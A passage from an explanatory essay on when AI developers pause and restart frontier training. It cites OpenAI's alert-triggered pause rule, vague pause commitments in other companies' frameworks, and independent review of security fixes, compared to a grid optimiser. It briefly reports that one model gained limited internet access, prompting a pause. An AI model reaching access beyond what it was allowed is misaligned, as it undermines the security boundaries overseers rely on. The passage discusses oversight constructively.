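AI developers already have some such rules, though alerts and security standards, not probabilities, trigger them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In August, OpenAI also kept a significant number of training and evaluation workloads paused until they met its new security standard. Many companies' written commitments are less definite. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such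 as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision.

The deployment also needs a rule for restarting. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October after tightening security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported finding several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The grid's operator loses money every day the optimiser is off, so someone else, such as the regulator, should confirm that the fault is gone before the optimiser returns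 to service.
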